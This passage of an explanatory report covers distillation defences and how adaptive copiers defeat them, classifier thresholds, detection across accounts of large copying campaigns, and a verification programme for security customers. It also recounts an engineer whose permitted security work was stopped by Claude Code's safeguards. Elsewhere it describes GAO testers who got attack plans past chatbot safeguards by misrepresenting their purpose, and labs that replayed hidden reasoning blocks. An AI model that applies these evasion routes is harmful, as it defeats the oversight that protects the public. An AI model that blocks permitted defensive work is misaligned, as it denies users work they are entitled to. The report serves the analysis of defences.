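If the API let the copier choose how the model's response began, the student's accuracy rose by about another five percentage points, and with enough requests it recovered almost completely at all five settings. Some providers still offer this option, but Anthropic's server has rejected such requests since Claude 4.6. Whether a defence works can therefore depend on an API option that its designers never considered.

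Libon and colleagues propose that every claim about a defence should specify *Q*, the number of requests the copier can make; *D*, the number of different questions the copier has; and *P*, the features of the API. The original test set *Q* equal to *D*, so the copier asked each question once. The defence does not hold honest customers to that limit. If the altered model is right 70% of the time and each attempt is independent, a customer who needs a correct answer will make 1/0.7, or about 1.4, attempts on average, and a copier can reasonably do the same.

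Allouah and colleagues describe the problem as a game. The provider chooses how to alter its output, *R*, while keeping it close enough to the original to be useful. The copier then chooses which examples to emphasise in training, *S*. If *v* measures how much an example helps the student, the outcome is:

*V* = min over *R* of max over *S* of E[*v*]

E[*v*] is the average value of the examples, weighted by the copier's choices. The provider tries to minimise it, knowing that the copier will then weight the examples to maximise it. Most earlier tests gave every example equal weight. When Allouah and colleagues let the student emphasise the more useful examples, its accuracy against leading defences was roughly 50% higher, so a student that scored 20% in the usual test would score about 30%. Their copier made no extra requests, so they consider this a lower bound on what a determined copier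 could achieve.

*DistillGuard* (2026), a benchmark of several defences, also tested only a naive copier, so it presents its results as upper bounds on how much the defences protect. Libon and colleagues found the same limitation in every study they reviewed, including PART and an April 2026 study of whether a copier could detect the changes.

A revised version of that study includes tests of an adaptive copier. In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Hartman, Choraria and colleagues (2026) delete a limited number of sentences that strongly influence the rest of the reasoning, starting with expressions of doubt, plans and self-checks. Their method, TARS, leaves the final answer unchanged, so it doesn't reduce the original model's accuracy.

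How easily the deletions can be detected depends on the measure. When up to ten sentences were removed from each solution to a set of mathematics problems, a language model acting as judge lowered its rating only from 4.62 to 4.05 out of 5. But the text became about 46% harder for another language model to predict, compared with at most 7% under antidistillation sampling. A copier who measured predictability might therefore notice TARS sooner than antidistillation sampling. With up to 30 deletions, the judge's rating fell to 2.56, so stronger protection also makes the text noticeably worse for customers.

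Hartman and colleagues also prove an upper limit on detectability:

*D*ₖₗ ≤ *km* ln(1/*γ*)

*D*ₖₗ measures how far the altered text departs statistically from ordinary text of the same length, *k* is the number of separate deletions, *m* is the number of earlier tokens that affect the next one, and *γ* is the lowest probability the model gives any possible token. The limit grows in proportion to the number of deletions and is too loose to reassure a provider. With ten deletions, 1,000 relevant tokens and a lowest probability of one in a million, the limit is about 138,000, whereas *D*ₖₗ would be near zero if the altered text were hard to tell from ordinary text.

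In the adaptive tests, the copier asked each question four times and kept the response that seemed least damaged. Under TARS, this barely changed the student's accuracy, from 11.85% to 11.94%, and a version of the attack that also filtered out repetition reduced it to 9.03%. Under antidistillation sampling, the same two attacks raised accuracy from 7.94% to 10.97% and 10.52%, respectively. TARS resisted the attacks better, but it was the weaker defense without them, and the copier's best result was still about one point higher against TARS. The tests used one student with a billion parameters, trained once for each condition. In other experiments, TARS had no meaningful effect on a general-knowledge benchmark or on one of the smaller students.

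A more recent defence changes the style of the reasoning. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) reports tests of this defence against copiers who rewrite the traces before training. An automatic paraphrasing tool didn't remove the defence's effect on a set of school mathematics problems. In another test, a general-purpose language model rewrote the traces, but the copier was assumed not to know which styles the defence used. That test therefore didn't cover a copier who had read the paper, a case Kerckhoffs's principle requires designers to consider.

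| Defence | What it changes | Tests against an adaptive copier |
| :- | :- | :- |
| PART, by Ding and colleagues | Removes self-talk and puts conclusions first | None in the original study |
| Antidistillation sampling | Favours words that hinder a student | Libon and colleagues recovered most of the lost accuracy |
| TARS, by Hartman and colleagues | Deletes influential sentences | Repeated questions barely helped the copier, but the test used one small student |
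| Style changes, in *Antidistillation is Cheap* | Varies how the model writes its reasoning | Paraphrasing failed, but the rewriting test assumed the copier didn't know the styles |

A copier who cannot repair the altered reasoning can ignore it and use the final answers. These defences are designed to keep those answers correct, because customers need them, and Zhang and colleagues reconstructed reasoning from answers alone. The quality of their student models depended partly on how many answers they collected. Providers can limit how many answers each account receives, but a copier with thousands of accounts can stay below the limit on each.

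## Classifiers, detection across accounts and identity checks

To stop someone from copying its model through thousands of accounts, a provider has to recognise the requests, link the accounts or find out who opened them. It can do all of this on its own servers, whatever software the customer runs. The same controls guard against people who want help with a weapon or a cyberattack.

### How a score becomes a block

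A classifier reads a request, an answer or a whole exchange and gives it a score, *s*, which should rise with the chance that the text is harmful. The provider chooses a threshold, *τ*, and the server blocks anything with *s* ≥ *τ*. A lower threshold lets fewer harmful requests through but blocks more harmless ones.

Suppose a provider receives 10 million requests a day, of which 1,000 are harmful. With these invented figures, three thresholds might give the following results.

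| Threshold | Harmful requests blocked | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked | Share of blocks that are correct |
| :- | -: | -: | -: | -: |
| Low | 990 | 10 | 99,990 | 1% |
| Medium | 950 | 50 | 9,999 | 9% |
| High | 800 | 200 | 1,000 | 44% |

At the low threshold, the classifier correctly identifies 99% of harmful requests and 99% of harmless ones, yet 99 of every 100 requests it blocks are harmless. Harmless requests outnumber harmful ones by almost 10,000 to one, so even a small error rate among them produces far more wrong blocks than correct ones.

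The best threshold depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let *p* be the probability that a request is harmful, *H* the harm an answer would then do, and *F* the cost of refusing an honest customer. Blocking is worthwhile if *pH* > (1 − *p*)*F*, or:

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *H*)

If a wrongful refusal costs $1 and a harmful answer would do $10,000 of damage, the provider should block any request with more than about a 0.01% chance of being harmful. If the answer would only give someone copying the model one more training example, a loss of five cents, the provider should block the request only if it is about 95% sure. A filter for weapons requests will therefore frustrate many more honest people than a filter against copying. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes a cautious policy on copying, in which the company blocks requests and bans accounts once it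 is confident that they belong to an illicit campaign.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a paper by Anthropic researchers, reports these trade-offs for classifiers that guard against universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that unlock a wide range of forbidden answers. The classifiers raised refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. In tests with machine-written jailbreaks, they cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%.

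*Constitutional Classifiers++* (January 2026) reported a refusal rate of 0.05% on ordinary traffic, which would be 5,000 refusals a day for the provider in the example. It also cut computation to a fortieth of its own baseline, partly by having a classifier that needs little computation check every exchange and pass only suspicious ones to a second, more demanding classifier. If the first classifier uses 1 unit of computation per exchange, the second uses 50, and the first passes on 1% of traffic, the average is 1.5 units per exchange. However, harmful exchanges that the first classifier misses never reach the second.

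A low miss rate doesn't stop someone who can keep trying. Anthropic describes a laboratory that sent more than 12,000 test requests, each with a different technique for extracting Claude's reasoning. The defences rejected the vast majority, but the laboratory used the techniques that worked in a larger attack. If each attempt has a probability *q* of succeeding, the chance of at least one success in *n* independent attempts is:

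1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

With *q* at one in 10,000 and 12,000 attempts, that comes to about 70%. The provider can make those attempts harder by closing accounts after repeated refusals. If it had closed each account after 20 refusals, the test would have needed about 600 accounts, but only a provider that linked those accounts would realise that one organisation was learning from all the refusals.

### Thousands of accounts, one customer

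On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages about 670 exchanges per account. A developer could reach that number through legitimate use, since one instruction to a coding agent can produce a long series of requests.

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the laboratories used commercial proxy services that resell access. These services run large networks of fraudulent accounts, spread across Anthropic's API and third-party cloud platforms. When Anthropic bans one account, the service replaces it. One network managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' requests with those of unrelated customers.

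| Company | Exchanges | What it wanted | Evidence that linked the accounts to it |
| :- | -: | :- | :- |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of other models' answers, and inoffensive versions of politically sensitive questions | Identical patterns, shared payment methods, coordinated timing, and metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis and computer vision | Metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
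| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use by agents | Metadata, infrastructure, and timing that matched its public product plans |

Anthropic describes a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its complete reasoning. Many honest customers might send such a prompt. It became suspicious when hundreds of coordinated accounts sent tens of thousands of variations, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

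If 500 accounts each send 100 variations of a request, an alarm set at 1,000 similar requests per account would never go off. If the provider groups the accounts by payment card, network address or wording, it finds 50,000 similar requests from what looks like one customer.

Several weak signs can also add up to strong evidence. Suppose one account in 10,000 belongs to a copier, and each sign is ten times as common among copiers' accounts as among honest ones. An account with three such signs has about a 9% chance of belonging to a copier, and one with four has about a 50% chance. These figures assume that the signs are independent. Employees of an honest company may share both a payment card and a network address, so the second sign would add little to the first.

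Copiers supply this evidence themselves, like the request fields described earlier. They can alter metadata fairly easily, but they still have to pay, connect over a network and send the questions they want answered, and disguising those takes money or time. Account-level detection is therefore more robust than a check for one optional field.

Anthropic attributed all three campaigns "with high confidence" and said other companies' observations corroborated its findings in some cases. The report is still the company's own account, based largely on records that outsiders can't inspect. Anthropic also had a policy interest in the findings, since it presented them as support for chip export controls it already favoured.

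### What the copiers did next

In June, Anthropic told two US senators that accounts linked to Alibaba had generated 28.8 million exchanges in about six weeks. eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* reports almost 25,000 accounts. In September, Anthropic described campaigns by seven companies since February and gave figures for five of them.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges |
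| :- | :- | -: |
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu, also called Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

These figures add up to about 190 million exchanges, nearly 12 times the February total. But the periods differ, and better detection would also raise the count, so the increase doesn't show how much the copying grew.

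Alibaba's campaign showed that a ban can achieve little on its own. Anthropic says that Alibaba used one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts with disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and home internet connections that disguised where the traffic came from. When Anthropic banned that pool, Alibaba quickly moved to another. Anthropic now tries to identify the organisation behind suspicious accounts before acting, so that it can close many at once.

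The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) lists several ways resellers get accounts: fictitious identities, fake or stolen credit cards, and API keys taken from legitimate companies or individuals. Stolen keys are especially awkward because the account has a real owner who may have used it honestly for years.

Some of the traffic was also hard to distinguish from ordinary use because it consisted of real customers' questions. Anthropic says Moonshot secretly forwarded these questions to Claude, then presented the answers as the work of its own model, Kimi. Over one ten-day period, Moonshot sent almost 300,000 requests this way through a network of 5,380 accounts, an average of fewer than six per account per day. The requests had no repeated template for a classifier to detect.

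According to Anthropic, DeepSeek also forwarded customers' requests, choosing them partly by looking for text that identified the customer's coding tool. This client-supplied signal worked well because customers didn't know about the check and had no reason to disguise their tools.

Both companies also recovered Claude's hidden reasoning by replaying encrypted blocks in new sessions. Matthew Green had found this weakness in May, and preserved thinking now addresses it.

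SenseTime bought recorded conversations from data vendors, so it didn't need an account to get them. MiniMax set up its own resale service through a shell company, apparently to collect its users' conversations. Closing a reseller's accounts can stop it from collecting more conversations, but it can't recover transcripts the reseller has already sold.

The evidence about Zhipu is more encouraging. Its researchers wanted to copy the hacking skills of Claude Fable 5, but gave up after the model's safeguards degraded the attacks. Anthropic says they switched to its older Opus 4.6 and another US company's model because they judged those models' safeguards weaker. Fable's server-side safeguards therefore worked against an organised adversary, although the adversary found an easier route.

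These investigations intrude on people's privacy. Anthropic's report describes a user, probably linked to the Chinese military, who asked what they thought was Kimi to analyse surveillance footage of one person. It also describes live passwords and internal documents in forwarded requests. Anthropic could describe these only because it had examined the conversations of people who had never knowingly sent anything to Claude.

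### The US government's advisory

On 8 September, two days before Anthropic's report, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) issued a joint advisory naming DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. Five of the six also appear in Anthropic's report. According to the agencies, the companies copied variants of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

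The agencies recommend looking for heavy use of flat-fee subscriptions, new accounts that immediately reach their limits, and traffic on the scale of a large company. They say the laboratories bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers. These signs are useful but would also flag honest users, such as a programmer who leaves an agent running overnight just after subscribing.

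The agencies also recommend subtly altering the responses to suspected copiers. This resembles Claude Code's decoy tools, except that the server would choose the recipients without a request from the client. Honest customers would face the same risk if the provider mistook them for copiers. The agencies warn that the laboratories already test the quality of the responses they collect to detect such countermeasures, and switch automatically to another route if one is blocked.

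Their last recommendation is to compare activity across model developers, cloud platforms and resellers of API access. This is meant to catch a copier whose activity on each route is too low to trigger an alarm. Anthropic was already sharing technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities in February.

The advisory supports Anthropic's general account, but some of its details are doubtful. For example, it dates DeepSeek's copying to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but its list of copied models includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. The list for Moonshot includes an open-weight OpenAI model that anyone can download.

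The agencies accept that distillation can be legitimate, but they infer from the scale and sophistication of these campaigns that copying is the core of the companies' AI development, not a supplement to it.

EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that the disclosures don't measure how much the wider Chinese AI sector depends on distillation. A count of exchanges measures how much a company collected, but not how much its model improved as a result.

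### Permission that the server can check

Security professionals often make requests that look like an attacker's. To find out whether a flaw is dangerous, for example, a tester may have to write a program that exploits it. The tester can tell the model that the system's owner has given permission, but a criminal can make the same claim. The claim is another value supplied by the client, and the server can't check it.

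A provider can instead verify the customer in advance and record the result on its own servers, where text in a prompt can't change it. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* uses this approach to relax the cybersecurity safeguards on recent Claude models for approved customers. The program has three levels of access.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
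| Typical work | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, confirming vulnerabilities | Authorised penetration tests and exploit development | Authorised high-risk tests of critical systems, such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations, which Anthropic reviews with the US government |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
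| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer | None |

Individuals need a government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations provide their registration details and describe their security work. Testing firms that want Red Team Access also need independent evidence, such as an accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a vulnerability. A smaller firm without either can submit proof that it has been in business for a year, the certifications of two testers, public information about its services, and a redacted report or client reference.

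Verifying who holds an account gives little information about the purpose of a particular request. Anthropic therefore prohibits some activities, including extortion and the mass destruction of data, at every level. It also requires most participants to accept data retention so that it can monitor for misuse.

A thief with a verified customer's API key could use that customer's access. To reduce this risk, Anthropic limits Defense Access to keys that expire within seven days, and plans to stop accepting API keys at that level on 15 December. The higher levels already require customers to turn off API keys. Anthropic's console enforces these rules and keeps a workspace inactive until it complies. For other requirements, such as background checks on staff, Anthropic relies on the organisation's own statement.

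If an organisation exceeds the limit on users, all its workspaces lose the special access until it is back within the limit. That could interrupt an urgent investigation, but it also stops a careless administrator from gradually opening the programme to the whole company.

### Verified status on other platforms

Verified status is useful only if it carries over to the cloud platforms a customer uses. Administrators link a cloud account to Anthropic's verification service by completing a step inside that account, which shows that they control it. All three levels are then available on Microsoft Foundry and both Google services. Customers who use Claude through another company's app can get only the lower two.

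An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* said that Amazon Bedrock could not yet support human review of automated safety flags, which the programme requires by default. Anthropic therefore offered the less restricted models on Bedrock only to organisations that already had an exemption from retention for Fable 5.1, meaning that the operator didn't keep their conversations.

Customers on Google's Agent Platform have to turn on data sharing with Anthropic for each model and location. A company that chose the platform to keep its data from Anthropic must give up that advantage to join.

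Cursor's *Cyber Safeguards* describes a similar trade-off in the programme as it stood before the three levels. Cursor could not keep its usual promise of zero data retention when a customer used a Claude model with the safeguards turned off. The exception applied only to that model, and an administrator could restrict it to a small security team. Cursor also told customers that the blocks came from Anthropic's API, so changing the editor's settings would not have removed them.

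OpenAI started a similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. At launch, individuals could verify their identity, companies could request access for a whole team, and researchers who needed more permissive models could apply to an invitation-only scheme. As in Anthropic's programme, the provider decided who qualified, and customers who accepted more scrutiny faced fewer restrictions.

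### Defenders who get blocked

The programme still makes honest people wait for access. techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026) is an angry account by a product engineer who had asked Claude Code to look for security problems in a project. Claude found and fixed one, but then the safeguards stopped the work. The engineer objected to having to wait several business days for approval, hand over an ID document and lose any exemption from data retention in order to protect a product they already controlled.

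Some of these complaints have partial answers. Anthropic's current target for Defense Access is two days, and organisations with a retention exemption for Fable or Mythos can keep it. Neither would much help a developer who learned of an attack in the morning and needed to test a fix that afternoon. Retained data and identity documents can also leak, so an applicant trying to reduce one risk takes on another.

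The engineer was doing honest defensive work but, because of the safeguards, eventually used GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from Zhipu, to confirm the problem and check the repair. According to Anthropic, Zhipu had tried to get around those safeguards in a campaign to copy the hacking skills of leading US models shortly before it released GLM 5.3.

techtipsy also argues that criminals don't apply for approval because they can use models without safeguards. As with other safeguards on closed models, that objection holds only for tasks that the unrestricted models can do. A provider could reduce the burden by setting the threshold separately for each kind of task, with fewer blocks on help that is already easy to get elsewhere.

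Anthropic may also refuse a legitimate security company whose identity it has confirmed, because of where the company operates or whom it serves. It considers whether a government could compel an organisation to share its access, and is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. Applicants can try again after seven days, but better evidence about their work wouldn't address a concern about their country's laws.

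### The GAO's covert tests

Safeguards that run entirely on the provider's servers can still fail. In spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) secretly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that all four produced information that could help someone plan an attack. Two provided information about an explosive device meant to cause mass casualties, and two about attacks on the electrical grid.

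The safeguards on every platform reacted by refusing, removing information or suspending an account. The investigators still got around them and obtained an attack plan from each platform in less than 12 hours. The information wasn't new, but GAO noted that the platforms had combined it within hours, a task that might otherwise have taken weeks or months.

GAO checked the plans through research, visits and interviews with experts. Brinsa (2026) reports in *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* that GAO counted a plan as viable if a person could probably carry it out, which doesn't mean the attack would succeed. One platform suggested a convention centre on a date when the centre had no event. GAO didn't publish which company produced which plan, so the results can't be used to rank the four companies. The companies say their products have changed since the tests.

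OpenAI reviewed 325 ChatGPT responses from the tests and found that only three, less than 1%, fell short of its current policy, according to Brinsa. GAO had still obtained a viable plan. A person can assemble one from many answers that each look acceptable, just as someone copying a model can assemble a training set from ordinary requests. A classifier that checks only the latest exchange will miss this, so the provider also has to examine the whole conversation.

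Brinsa argues that the safeguards judge a user's intent from context the user has written. Anthropic told GAO that determined testers can sometimes get harmful content "by misrepresenting the purpose of a request". The server evaluates the stated purpose, but its only evidence is what the user wrote. A classifier can partly avoid this problem by judging what the answer would enable, whatever reason the user gives, but it will then refuse more people who have good reasons.

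Account status can be a weak signal too. SpaceXAI, the company that makes Grok, said that paid US accounts receive different moderation, and the news site FedScoop reported that the company considers them lower risk. But a paid subscription is poor evidence of who the customer is or what they intend, because resellers can easily obtain cards and accounts.

One company suspended GAO's account, but only after the test had ended. The suspension might have prevented further misuse, but GAO already had the plan. Detection across accounts has the same limitation when it finds a copying campaign after several million exchanges. Stopping the next million is still worthwhile, but late detection may not be enough for weapons, where a single answer could contribute to serious harm.

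GAO warned in its *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025) that no current generative AI system was immune to misuse, even with safeguards. Its later covert tests showed that getting past those safeguards didn't necessarily require a well-funded laboratory.

### Holding back the model

A provider that doesn't trust its filters can decline to release the model. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models. The aim was to let safety and security measures keep up with development, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). *Anthropic pauses widespread release of new advanced AI models* (Crossmap News, 2026) reported that the pause will last until Anthropic has better systems for flagging harmful activity.

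A modified client or a false claim in a prompt cannot get around this decision, because the public has no access to the model. Honest customers lose access too, including defenders who might have used the model to repair their systems. The pause applies to general release, not to AI development as a whole. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

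Anthropic could still give a new model to a small group of verified organisations. That would test the safeguards on customers it has reason to trust before a wider release, but it wouldn't show how well the safeguards work against an adversary with thousands of accounts. Outside testers would have to simulate that attack, and Anthropic would have to decide how much success by the testers it would accept before ending the pause.
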